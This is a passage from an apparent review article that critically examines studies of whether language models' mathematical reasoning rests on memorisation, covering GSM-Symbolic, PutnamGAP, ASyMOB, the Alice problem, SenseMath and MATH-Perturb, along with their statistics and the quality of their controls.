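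The variation between fillings is weak evidence for this. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) pointed out that any score on 100 questions varies by chance. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each question, its scores would have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 4 points. Gemma2-9b-it's 50 scores had a standard deviation of only 3, probably because some questions are easier than others. A question that a model always or never solves adds nothing to the spread.

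Chance also affects the scores on the originals. For a model that scores near 85%, a test of 100 questions has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so a fall of 5 or 6 points in one model could be due to chance. When Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately, three of the 25 did significantly worse on the variants and one did significantly better.

Two of those four results are also doubtful because the published GSM-Symbolic averages and standard deviations for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b are identical to those for their instruction-tuned versions. Yet on the original questions, the two versions differ by 17 points for Gemma and 13 for Llama. A copying error would explain the match, and it would also create a large false difference between scores on the originals and the variants.

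In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their significance test, which treats the score on the original problems as exact, but accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions. Scores may still have declined on the variants. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was towards the upper end of the 50 scores on the variants. Ivanova and colleagues also found some evidence of a general decline when they analysed seven largely unrelated models together.

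Ivanova and colleagues also proposed a cause other than memory for the drop in accuracy, which is that the variants use bigger numbers. One GSM8K question has a total of 62 and the answer 14. Its template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200, so it cannot reproduce the original question. They measured how often two models get sums of various lengths right. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would do all three sums in this question correctly 86.6% of the time with smaller numbers that fit the original, compared with 82.1% for the published ranges. This 4.5-point difference is close to the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole test, but for Llama3-8b-instruct the estimated difference was only 0.8 points.

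Two years later, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found the same shift towards larger numbers across the whole dataset. They reran 20 of the open models and analysed the answers with a mixed model, a statistical method that here lets each question have its own level of difficulty. Only eight of the 20 models performed significantly differently on originals and variants, even before correction for running 20 tests. When the analysis accounted for the size of the numbers, the difference was no longer significant for four of those eight.

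Długosz and colleagues then looked for causes by rewriting the eight worked examples that open every prompt. When the examples gave their solutions as Python code, so that a computer did the arithmetic, the effect disappeared for Microsoft's Phi-2, which suggests that it had trouble with larger sums. The effect disappeared for Gemma-2b when the examples first listed the known quantities and the goal. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were fully or partly immune to the size of the numbers, and the only explanation the researchers saw for these two was patterns learnt in training.

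For five of the eight models, including these two, the effect appeared with the original worked examples but with none of the four alternatives. This is hard to explain by memorisation, because a model that had memorised GSM8K questions should have kept its advantage on them whichever examples it was given, unless its memory depended on the exact format of the prompt. The re-test covered only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), all from 2024 or earlier.

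### Adding a clause

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made some questions longer. In one of them, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. A longer version lowers the price to $0.30 after 25 minutes, so an hour costs $24. The longest version also takes 25% off any bill over $10, which brings the cost to $18. Gemma2-9b-it scored 79.1%, 68.1% and 41.8% on questions of the three lengths, while o1-preview stayed between 92% and 96%.

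Scores fell more steeply with each added clause, which Mirzadeh and colleagues considered consistent with their view that models do not reason formally. Ivanova and colleagues replied that more operations mean more chances of an arithmetic slip, even for a model that understands the question. This explains why scores fall, but if each clause carried the same risk, the score would shrink by the same factor each time. Instead, Gemma2-9b-it kept 86% of its score after the first added clause and 61% of the remainder after the second. The second clause may be harder. These longer questions test the effect of added difficulty, so they cannot serve as surface-only variants.

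Accuracy fell sharply when questions included an extra clause that should not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. On questions of this kind, called GSM-NoOp, GPT-4o scored 63.1%, compared with 94.9% without the extra clause. o1-preview fell from 92.7% to 77.4% and Phi-3-mini from 80.7% to 18%. Two smaller models did no better when the prompt contained eight solved variations of the same question without the clause, or eight other questions whose solutions ignored such a clause.

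Ivanova and colleagues found that these falls were statistically significant for every model. It is harder to tell what the models got wrong. Mirzadeh and colleagues believe that models turn statements into operations without understanding them, for instance by treating any mention of a discount as a multiplication. But school problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so a solver may reasonably assume that every number matters.

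The published examples include both clear errors and more debatable ones. One question gives current prices, mentions that they were 10% lower last year, and asks what Liam should pay now. The answer is $291, and o1-preview's answer of $261.90 is plainly wrong. In another, someone buys ten loaves at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each, and plans to donate three loaves and two muffins. The question asks how much more the loaves cost than the muffins, and the expected answer is $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. This is a mistake, but it reflects a possible reading of why the question mentions a donation.

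A re-run in March 2026 suggests that unclear questions of this sort explain much of the fall. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new distracting clauses, and GPT-5.5 judged 117 of them to be truly irrelevant. The large drop of 2024 reappeared with the full set of clauses, but with the 117, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which is within the range of chance. The filter may make the models look better than they are, since a clause that misleads one language model may also be judged relevant by another and removed. A more lenient filter, which kept 36% of the clauses, also left no drop distinguishable from zero.

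An irrelevant clause is a poor control for a matched-pair study. It does not change the arithmetic, but it requires the model to make an extra decision about what the question means, and the model can decide wrongly even if it does the mathematics correctly.

### Renamed variables and new constants in competition problems

Renaming a variable avoids both problems, because it changes neither the arithmetic nor the meaning. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, did this with 1,051 problems from the 1938 to 2024 Putnam, a difficult American competition for undergraduates. They made four variants of each problem with new variable names, and a fifth that kept the steps of the solution but changed the constants. The full collection, PutnamGAP, has 6,306 items.

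The table gives the change in points from the original score, which stands in brackets beside each model's name.

| Change | Example of a new name | o3 (51.5%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (78.3%) | Claude Opus 4 (26.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive name | populationDensity | +1.3 | −3.1 | −3.5 |
| Unrelated words | walnutVioletTerrace | −3.8 | −4.1 | −4.3 |
| Misleading term | primeFieldOrder, for a real number | −2.0 | −5.6 | −4.8 |
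| Random string | xcQ7h2ZfRw9v | −4.7 | −5.4 | −5.1 |
| New constants | (names unchanged) | −12.9 | −14.9 | −12.7 |

Renaming usually lowered these models' accuracy by 2 to 6 points. Hao and colleagues could measure such small losses because they compared each problem with its own variant instead of comparing two averages. They repeated two of the renamings on an older collection of school algebra problems, where random strings lowered accuracy from 93.6% to 89.3%. In that test, 35 answers changed from right to wrong and 13 from wrong to right. A random string is unlikely to help a model solve a problem, so the 13 gains indicate how often answers change by chance. A similar number of the 35 losses are probably also due to chance, which leaves about 22 caused by the new names.

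The reason names matter at all is less clear. Memorisation may be part of the cause, since Putnam problems and their solutions have been in print for decades. But a long random string that recurs throughout a proof is also harder to copy and track, for people as well as models. The small effect of descriptive names fits either explanation, because they are easy to read and also hint at what the variable stands for.

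Changing the constants lowered scores much more than renaming did, as one would expect if models recalled solutions to well-known problems. Claude Opus 4 had the largest relative drop, losing nearly half of its score. But the variants with new constants are less certain to be correct, because each needs a new answer or proof, whereas renaming leaves the mathematics of the original solution intact. OpenAI's o3 wrote the new problems and their solutions, and five further runs of o3 then had to accept each problem twice in a row.

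Hao and colleagues calculate that a faulty problem would survive this process less than once in ten billion times. They assume that a run of o3 wrongly accepts a faulty problem 4% of the time, and that the runs make their mistakes independently. The 4% comes from one mistaken decision among 25 rejected problems, so it doesn't measure how often o3 wrongly accepts a faulty problem. Five runs of the same model are also likely to miss the same faults. Better evidence comes from a spot check of a tenth of the items, which found no substantive errors.

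Even a correct variant may be harder than its original, because competition problems often use numbers chosen to work out neatly. *Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, by Hong, Wu and colleagues, presents RV-Bench, a test of new numbers in 230 problems. One problem starts from a right triangle whose shorter sides are 10 and 24. The third side is exactly 26, and the answer, the cosine of an angle, is 5/13. The program then draws the two shorter sides at random from 5 to 30. With 16 and 10, the third side is √356 and the answer is 0.85 after rounding. The method is the same, but the solver now has to work out a square root that isn't a whole number. Hong and colleagues also marked answers by exact text match, so 8/√89 would not match 0.85, even though the two are equal to two decimal places.

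Half of the 230 problems come from MATH, a collection of school competition problems, and half from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise. Each has five variants. All 33 models did worse on the MATH variants than on the originals. OpenAI's o3-mini lost 4.9 percentage points (from 97.4% to 92.5%), and Qwen2.5-Math, a small model trained specially for mathematics, lost 15.1. Hong and colleagues found no significant increase in calculation errors, so they discounted number size as a cause.

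Hong and colleagues also counted how often a model solved all five variants of a problem. GPT-4o solved 76.7% of the MATH variants overall and all five variants for 57.4% of the problems. If its successes had been distributed at random, it would have solved all five for only about 27% of the problems. Its successes therefore clustered heavily by problem, as they would if it had a working method for some problems and not for others. Hong and colleagues instead interpret differences like the one between 76.7% and 57.4% as a sign of inconsistency.

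The opposite pattern, where a model solves the original but fails on at least four of the five variants, looks most like recall. DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and GPT-4o each did this on 7 of the 115 MATH problems, although GPT-4o was much weaker overall. If the seven problems were the same for all three models, the cause would more likely be a fault in the programs that produced the variants, or an awkward rounding rule, than memorisation by three separately trained models.

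### Symbols, large numbers and disguised 1s

ASyMOB separates several of these effects. Shalyt and colleagues began with 100 problems in pure notation, including integrals, limits, series and differential equations, and produced 35,368 items in all. One of the originals asks for the limit of

(2 tan(x/2) / x)^(3/x²)

as x approaches 0. Near 0, the expression in brackets is about 1 + x²/12. Raising this to the power 3/x² gives e^(3/12), so the limit is e^(1/4). The same method solves each of these variants:

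- **Symbolic:** A · (2 tan(Bx/2) / (Bx))^(3C/(Bx)²), with the limit A·e^(C/4).
- **Numeric:** the same expression with A = 17, B = 91 and C = 57, and the limit 17·e^(57/4).
- **Equivalent:** the original with the 3 in its exponent multiplied by sin²(−Fx) + cos²(Fx). That factor always equals 1, so the limit is still e^(1/4).

Some items contain several of these disguised 1s, in more complicated forms. The models could simplify each form when given it alone. Equivalent variants make up more than half of the collection, so they strongly affect the total scores. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The language models did not run programs, except in the row marked "with code".

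| System | Originals | Symbolic | Numeric | Equivalent | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 75.9 | 72.6 | 84.7 | 78.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 78.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 | 78.3 |
| o4-mini | 95 | 71.8 | 78.1 | 79.0 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78 | 64.2 | 59.5 | 39.2 | 45.4 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 34.5 | 32.3 | 9.3 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o with code | 76 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 15.1 | 35.3 |
| SymPy | 100 | 56.7 | 65.2 | 21.9 | 39.2 |

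The three strongest models, all from 2025, lost 16 to 17 points on the whole collection. Weaker models sometimes lost more than half of their score. Shalyt and colleagues conclude that most models rely on memorised patterns, but that the strongest have begun to generalise.

SymPy's result, in the last row of the table, complicates this conclusion. SymPy works by fixed rules and has no training data to memorise, yet it fell from 100% to 39.2%, further than most of the language models. Shalyt and colleagues checked the original problems with computer algebra systems, so SymPy was bound to do well on them, which explains part of the fall. But its failures on the variants show that a solver can work entirely with symbols and still fail when a formula becomes longer or takes an unusual form. A fall under surface changes is therefore not in itself a sign of memorisation.

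Two comparisons in ASyMOB come closer to isolating the effect of memorisation. In the simplest numeric variants, every added symbol becomes 1, so the limit above turns into 1 · (2 tan(1·x/2) / (1·x))^(1·3/(1·x)²), which is slightly longer but no harder. Some expressions grew by only 3–4%, yet scores fell by half or more in some cases. Difficulty seems unlikely to explain this. Length alone is not the cause either, because models did worse with letters than with one-digit numbers, which take up the same space.

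In the other comparison, the researchers simulated contamination by putting the original question and its answer into the prompt. On the variants full of 1s, which are near-copies of the originals, scores rose by 43.5 points for Nvidia's Nemotron Super, 27 for GPT-4o and 2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On variants with three-digit numbers or three symbols, which differ more from the originals, the gains were 6.8, 5.1 and 2 points respectively. A high score on these harder variants is therefore difficult to attribute to leaked originals.

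Letting models run code helped the weaker ones most. It roughly doubled GPT-4o's total score, and in one group of numeric variants the gain was 37.7 points. The strongest models did not benefit, with o4-mini falling from 78.1% to 76.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 78.5% to 69.5%. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that a simple call to SymPy cannot solve the problems these models still get wrong.

Computer algebra systems can also give wrong answers. According to Shalyt and colleagues, WolframAlpha returned a false result for the version of the limit with A, B and C. SymPy fails to recognise that sinh(log(Qx + √(Q²x² + 1))) / (Qx) equals 1, although log(y + √(y² + 1)) is the inverse hyperbolic sine of y. GPT-4o got one integral wrong, and the computer algebra systems could not solve it. When the researchers told GPT-4o to simplify the integral by a substitution and pass the result to Mathematica,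 the two together found the answer.

### One short problem with different numbers

Most of the losses reported so far are averages over many problems. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, instead used a single easy problem. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. The researchers chose four pairs of values for N and M, none larger than 7, and gave each version to a model at least 30 times.

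GPT-4 solved one version almost every time and another almost never. With 60 attempts at each, the margin of error is at most about 13 points, so chance cannot explain a difference this large. Large numbers or awkward notation cannot explain it either. Averaged over the four versions, GPT-4o was right 59% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Many other models of that period scored near zero.

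Three control problems begin with the same sentence about Alice's brothers and sisters, and each tests one part of the task:

- How many brothers does Alice's sister have? The answer is N, and the solver only has to understand the family.
- How many siblings does Alice have? The answer is N + M, which also requires choosing an addition.
- How many girls are there in total? The answer is M + 1, the same sum as in the main problem.

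Models did well on all three controls, and the swings between versions mostly disappeared, so they could read the sentence, do the sum and count Alice as a girl. The remaining step is to see the family from the brother's side. This may be difficult for a model, but it is equally difficult in all four versions, so it cannot explain why a model passes one and fails another. The controls therefore rule out more explanations than a surface-only variant could alone. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models failed to recognise the same structure in all four versions.

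They also showed how training can hide the weakness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after they published the problem in May 2024, solved nearly all versions of it but did badly on a closely related problem that was not yet public and includes both Alice and a brother named Bob. To test whether leaked examples could produce this pattern, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the original problem. Its score rose from near zero to nearly perfect on most versions, and it also did well when Bob simply replaced Alice, but it still failed on the unpublished problem. The experiment shows that training on leaked examples would be enough to produce Claude's pattern of results, though it does not prove that Claude's training data contained the problem.

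Reasoning models did better, though not always by much. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 was right 59% of the time and o1-mini 53%, and their accuracy again varied widely with the numbers used. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 94.3% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on the problem about friends. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged over 70% on this and two harder versions, and their accuracy varied only slightly with the numbers. The newest of these models dates from early 2025. Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that their set of problems is too narrow to show how common such failures are.

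The swings also matter for the design of matched pairs. If a researcher had used the version of the Alice problem that GPT-4 did best on as the base item, and put the numbers from the version it did worst on into the changed item, GPT-4 might have passed the first and failed the second because of the numbers alone. The result would have looked like a failure to notice the new structure. A matched set therefore needs several sets of numbers for each structure, balanced as in the exponential family.

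## Pairs in which only one problem has a quick route

The choice of numbers should have made no difference in the Alice problem, but in another kind of pair it determines whether there is a quick way to the answer. Taking out the common factor turns 387 × 46 + 387 × 54 into 387 × 100, while 387 × 46 + 378 × 54 has no such shortcut. Long multiplication solves both, so a model can answer both correctly without noticing the common factor.

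Psychologists have used this design with children. In *Spontaneously spotting and applying shortcuts in arithmetic* (2014), Godau, Haider and colleagues gave 20 primary school pupils sums such as 8 + 5 + 7. Some sums repeated the previous one in a new order, such as 5 + 7 + 8, so a child who noticed could reuse the answer. The researchers balanced the sizes of the numbers so that these sums were no easier for a child who missed the repetition. The children answered the repeated sums faster, but their error rates did not differ significantly, so a test that recorded only accuracy would have missed the effect.

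Errors in the answer key undermine an early comparison of this kind for language models. Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, used six pairs of equations from a psychology experiment. In 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, the 7s cancel and leave 5 + 9, while 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ? needs the full calculation. When GPT-4o wrote out its working, it scored four out of six on the shortcut problems and five out of six on the longer ones. But three of the twelve printed answers are wrong, two for shortcut problems and one for a longer problem. For example, the printed answer to 9 + 7 + 6 = ? + 6 is 15 instead of 16. A perfect solver marked against this key would therefore get the same scores as GPT-4o.

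### How SenseMath is built

Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SenseMath*, used the design on a much larger scale, with 4,800 multiple-choice questions covering eight kinds of shortcut.

| Category | What a solver can notice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude estimation | Both factors are near powers of 10 | 10,200 × 9,800 is about 100 million |
| Structural shortcut | A factor is just below a round number | 98 × 34 = 3,400 − 68 |
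| Relative distance | Two fractions are close to the same value | 10/11 and 11/12 are both just under 1 |
| Cancellation | Two terms almost cancel | 71 + 28 − 27 = 71 + 1 |
| Compatible numbers | Nearby numbers multiply easily | 248 × 4,012 is about 250 × 4,000 |
| Landmark comparison | A percentage is near a familiar one | 49% is about a half |
| Equation reasoning | Terms on the two sides can be combined | 23 + 22 = ? + 18 |
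| Option elimination | Only one option is possible | 70 × 16 must end in 0 |

Each category has 50 templates, which a program filled with numbers of 2, 4, 8 and 16 digits. Each length has a strong version with a clean shortcut, a weak version whose shortcut leaves some work to do, and a control version with no effective shortcut. To check the controls, Zhuang and colleagues wrote a simple solver that applies only the intended shortcut. It got at least 70% of the strong versions right and about 25% of the controls, the rate expected from guessing among four options.

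Longer numbers add work to the standard method but barely affect the shortcut. The fraction 10/11 is 1/11 short of 1, and 11/12 is only 1/12 short, so 11/12 is larger. The same argument shows that 1111/1112 is larger than 1110/1111. Cross-multiplying means comparing 120 with 121 for the short fractions and 1,234,320 with 1,234,321 for the long ones, where a slip in the last digit could reverse the result. Long multiplication of two d-digit numbers takes d² single-digit products, or 4, 16, 64 and 256 at SenseMath's lengths of 2, 4, 8 and 16 digits. If one factor is 2 below a power of 10, a solver can append zeros to the other factor and subtract twice the original factor, whatever the length.

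Long multiplication was still difficult for the models of early 2026. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) measures the load of a multiplication as the total number of digits in the numbers being multiplied times the number of those digits that are non-zero. Two four-digit numbers without zeros have a load of 64, and two eight-digit numbers without zeros have a load of 256. On typed numbers, estimated accuracy fell to 50% at a load of about 53 for GPT-4o, 69 for GPT-5.4 and 70 for Grok 4.20. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to a load of 100, and its accuracy began to fall only at around 360, but it wrote at least ten times as much as the other models.

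### Using a shortcut

SenseMath tests whether a model can use a shortcut, judge whether one applies, and write a problem that has one. Zhuang and colleagues tested five small models from 2025 or earlier: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-30B, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini. Each model answered every question under three prompts. One asked for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, another encouraged intuition and easy calculations, and the last prohibited shortcuts. GPT-4.1-mini then classified each response by whether it used a shortcut.

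With the ordinary prompt, the models used shortcuts in 20–39% of their responses to the strong four-digit questions. Encouraging shortcuts raised this to 68–86%, and prohibiting them cut it to 9% or less. The exact rates are uncertain because a person who labelled 100 responses found shortcuts more often than GPT-4.1-mini did, by an average of 19 percentage points across the groups compared. But the person also found a large increase with encouragement, from 40% to 88%.

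The models may understand the shortcuts despite their low rate of unprompted use. The ordinary prompt asks for step-by-step work, and psychologists have found that about half of adults miss the shortcut in sums like 6 + 38 − 35. The models also used shortcuts more often when doing so saved more work, in 37–59% of responses on sixteen-digit problems.

The effect of encouragement on accuracy is harder to interpret. The table shows the percentages of correct answers at eight digits, each based on 400 questions.

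| Model | Strong, ordinary prompt | Strong, encouraged | Control, ordinary prompt | Control, encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80 | 95 | 65 | 83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75 | 82 | 55 | 62 |
| Qwen3-30B | 57 | 74 | 47 | 52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70 | 70 | 59 | 52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62 | 57 | 51 | 50 |

Zhuang and colleagues emphasise that GPT-4.1-mini gained 15 points on the strong versions, but it also gained 18 points on the controls, which should have had no shortcut. Either the controls have quick routes of their own or the prompt helped in some other way. The prompt may have helped by making responses shorter, because the study cut every response off at 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Writing out all 64 digit products of an eight-digit multiplication would leave only eight tokens for each. At eight digits, encouragement improved results on the strong versions relative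 to the controls only for the two Qwen models.

On the strong versions of the four-digit problems, GPT-4o-mini did best when the prompt prohibited shortcuts and required it to write out every digit. It scored 90.5% with that prompt, compared with 78% with the ordinary prompt and about 84% with the prompt that encouraged shortcuts.

### Judging and writing

To test judgement, Zhuang and colleagues asked the models whether each of 251 problems could be solved "significantly faster using mental math or a clever observation". GPT-4o-mini said yes every time, so it was right on all the strong versions and wrong on all the controls, which would give it a pair score of zero.

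About two thirds of the problems were strong versions, so answering yes every time would score about 66%. The five models scored between 61% and 66%. GPT-4.1-mini answered yes for 89% of the strong versions and 84% of the controls, and Llama-3.1-8B for 83% and 79%, so neither model's answers depended much on the version. Recognising a shortcut in a finished solution was easier, and GPT-4.1-mini classified 91% of 80 solutions correctly.

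In the writing task, each model received a description of one kind of shortcut, with an example, and had to write a new strong problem and a matching control. A program then applied six checks, including whether the answers were right and whether the shortcut worked in the strong problem but not in the control. In 96 attempts each, Qwen3-30B passed all six checks 23 times (24%), GPT-4.1-mini 17 times (18%) and Llama-3.1-8B twice (2%). Many attempts failed on arithmetic. For example, GPT-4.1-mini rounded both factors in 1,980 × 2,050 to 2,000 and gave the exact answer as 4,000,000 instead of 4,059,000.

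The most common failure was a strong problem without the required shortcut, but the checks sometimes rejected problems that had an easy route. The program rejected Qwen3-8B's problem 2,500 × 4,000 because 2,500 is not near a power of 10, even though it can be solved as 25 × 4 with zeros added. The checks could also be too lenient. One published control by Llama-3.1-8B is marked correct although its answer is 40,000 too high.

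Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the models can carry out shortcuts but do not understand when or why they work. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar gap, in which seven models often failed to classify, produce or edit examples of a concept they could define correctly. However, the strength of SenseMath's evidence from the judging task depends on the quality of the controls.

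### Quick routes in the controls

The paper prints four pairs of two-digit problems as examples, and all four controls can be solved quickly in the head.

| Strong version | Control | A quick route through the control |
|---|---|---|
| 98 × 34 | 47 × 40 | 47 × 4 = 188, then add a zero |
| 71 + 28 − 27 | 71 + 28 − 118 | 99 − 118 = −19 |
| 23 + 22 = ? + 18 | 20 + 93 + ? = 59 + 49 | 113 + ? = 108, so −5 |
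| 70 × 16 | 33 × 87 | The answer is below 33 × 90 = 2,970 |

The last control, 33 × 87, comes with the options 3,031, 2,973, 3,187 and 2,871, all of which the paper describes as plausible. But the answer must be less than 33 × 90, or 2,970, which rules out every option except 2,871. If a model answers that 33 × 87 or 47 × 40 can be solved a faster way, it is arguably right, but SenseMath marks it wrong.

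These controls also break Zhuang and colleagues' own rule that the numbers in a control end in two digits between 25 and 75 and are not multiples of 10. Each printed control contains at least one number that the rule excludes (40, 118, 20, 93 or 87). If the other controls follow the rule, the printed ones may be worse than the rest. Even then, two-digit controls would be a problem, because every two-digit number is within 5 of a multiple of 10 and a solver can always round and then correct.

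Some pairs differ in more than the shortcut. Changing 27 to 118 removes the near-cancellation, but it also adds a digit and makes the result negative (−19), so a model that gets it wrong may have trouble with signs. In the equation pair, the control has an extra number, a blank on the other side and a negative answer.

The solver that Zhuang and colleagues used to check their controls could not detect other shortcuts, because it tried only the intended one. It showed that this shortcut fails on the controls, but the judging question covers any clever observation. The five models did better on the writing task, which required a control where "the same shortcut" fails, and produced one in 80–87% of attempts. This is weak evidence of understanding, since most randomly chosen numbers would also block the shortcut, but it fits the view that the wording of the judging question caused much of the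 poor result on the judging task.

The claim that models over-use shortcuts is therefore weaker than the 0% for GPT-4o-mini suggests. Without encouragement, all five models used shortcuts more often on the strong four-digit versions than on the controls. GPT-4.1-mini used them in 20% of strong versions and 1% of controls, even though its yes-or-no judgements barely differed between the two.

The best evidence of harmful over-use of shortcuts comes from Qwen3-8B. When the prompt encouraged shortcuts, its accuracy on sixteen-digit controls fell from 50% to 34%, while its accuracy on the strong versions stayed at 56%. But that prompt told the model to use "only easy calculations", and the controls need hard ones, so it may have been following instructions rather than misjudging the problem.

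### A better control

A better control removes the shortcut and leaves the work of the standard method as it was. For near-cancellation, a pair could look like this:

- Strong version: 3,456 + 7,263 − 7,261 = 3,458
- Control: 3,456 + 7,263 − 6,127 = 4,592

The last number in the control has the same four digits as the last number in the strong version, but in a different order. Both results are positive four-digit numbers. A solver who works from left to right reaches 10,719 in both versions and then borrows in the same columns. Only the strong version lets the solver replace two large numbers with 2.

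Multiplication problems with the same number of digits can differ in difficulty. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested five small models on 16,991 multiplications and found that accuracy fell as the number of carries rose, even among numbers of the same length. The only exception was the group with the longest numbers, which had too few carry-free problems to compare. By their count, 40 × 22 has no carries and 99 × 55 has carries in three columns. In SenseMath's printed pair, 98 × 34 has carries in three columns and the control, 47 × 40, has carries in two, so the control is easier even by long multiplication.

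Balter and colleagues went further by estimating how much work each problem takes by three methods: long multiplication, splitting a number into parts, and rounding then correcting. They kept a problem only if one method took the least work by a fixed margin, and they included pairs that differ in a single cue, such as whether a number is near a round one. The choice of easiest method still depends on which shortcuts their formula covers. Their list of round numbers includes 50 and 100 but not 80, and they label 79 × 68 as a problem for long multiplication, although rounding to 80 and correcting is quicker: 80 × 68 − 68 = 5,440 − 68 = 5,372.

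They also tested whether two Qwen models favour the method that takes the least work, by measuring how readily each model would continue with a short description of each of three methods. The models favoured the least-work method in 28.5–34% of cases, about what a random choice would give. This test measures how natural each description is as a continuation, and a model may use a different method when it solves the problem.

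SenseMath also tests models with shortcuts prohibited. Well-matched versions should then be equally hard, because the model has to write out every step. On four-digit problems, GPT-4.1-mini scored 91% on the strong versions and 90% on the controls, but on eight-digit problems it scored 60% and 29%. It used a shortcut in 18% of the eight-digit strong versions despite the prohibition. Even if all of those answers were right, it solved 51% of the rest, still well above its score on the controls. So either the eight-digit controls are harder for reasons other than the missing shortcut, or the limit on response length cut off more of the responses to them.

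The judging task also needs a question with one defensible answer. *Reliable Use of Lemmas via Eligibility Reasoning and Section-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from geometry. A lemma (a result used as a step in a proof) requires a way of measuring distance that is unchanged by multiplication from either side, but the problem guarantees this for the left side only. The lemma's conditions are therefore not met, and a model that says they are is wrong. For the cancellation pair above, a comparable question would be whether the last two numbers differ by less than 10, but questions of this kind direct the model to the relevant part of the problem.

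### Evidence from stronger models

Han, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, tested stronger models than SenseMath did, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, on 242 mathematical and 236 logic puzzles. Using o3 as the judge, they found that the strongest models used brute force less often than small ones, but every model sometimes used it where the human solution relied on an insight. The models also used brute force more often when they could not accurately summarise the human solution, which suggests that they could not grasp the insight.

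In one puzzle, o3 had to check a candidate number, 416723, by adding up all six rotations of its digits. It wrote out the six numbers and got 2,555,553. A quicker route was to multiply the sum of the digits, 23, by 111,111, because each digit appears once in every position. Han and colleagues had no matching puzzles in which the tempting shortcut fails, so their results can show when a model misses a shortcut but not when it uses one wrongly.

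As models improve, they may answer both versions of a pair correctly almost every time, and accuracy would then no longer show whether a model used the structure. Researchers could instead count the tokens in each response, as Godau and colleagues timed the children. Zhuang and colleagues did this for 171 MATH-500 problems that they judged suitable for shortcuts. With a prompt that encouraged shortcuts, Qwen3-8B used 10% fewer tokens (340 instead of 376), while its accuracy barely changed (65.0% instead of 64.5%). Without matched controls, though, the reduction could come from terser writing as easily as from shortcuts.

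## Pairs in which the familiar method stops working

Long multiplication solves both problems in a SenseMath pair, so a model that misses the shortcut can still answer both correctly. The school method fails on one of the opening equations, so a model that only applies that method can't solve both. Pairs of this kind test for memorised heuristics most directly, provided the changed problem is no harder than the original and has one clear answer. Most published tests meet one of these conditions better than the other.

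### How MATH-Perturb changes a problem

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) takes 279 problems from the hardest of the five levels of MATH, a collection of school competition problems, and adds two new versions of each. The "simple" version changes numbers or other details but keeps the method of solution, so it serves as a control for surface changes. The "hard" version contains a small edit that should stop the original method from working.

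Both new versions of each problem had to change the original as little as possible but have a different answer, so that a model could not score by repeating a remembered answer. Twelve PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote the new versions, and a second annotator checked each answer independently. The researchers then re-examined every problem on which OpenAI's o1-mini disagreed with the answer key. This catches errors in the key that cause o1-mini's answers to be marked wrong, but would miss a wrong answer that o1-mini also gave.

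The wording of the hard versions stayed close to that of the originals. When Huang and colleagues used standard text-matching software to search the 279 originals for the source of each hard version, it nearly always ranked the right one first.

In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three of them are picked at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people from ten. A consecutive group is fixed by its middle person, so there are 10 such groups, and the probability is 10/120, or 1/12.

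In the hard version, the three present in a specific order. The first and second presenters must be neighbours, and so must the second and third. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, and the other two must be the people on either side, in either order. That gives 20 successful choices and a probability of 20/720, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly noted that all three must sit together, but answered 1/12, overlooking that the second presenter has to be in the middle.

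The example also shows how loosely the rule about methods can apply. The original solution counts groups by their middle person, and the same idea solves the hard version, but copying the original calculation without accounting for the order fails.

### What the scores show

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the 18 models tested. None was allowed to run code, because a brute-force program trivially solves many of the problems. For the last column, the prompt also included the original problem and its solution.

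| Model | Originals | Simple | Hard | Hard, original solution shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
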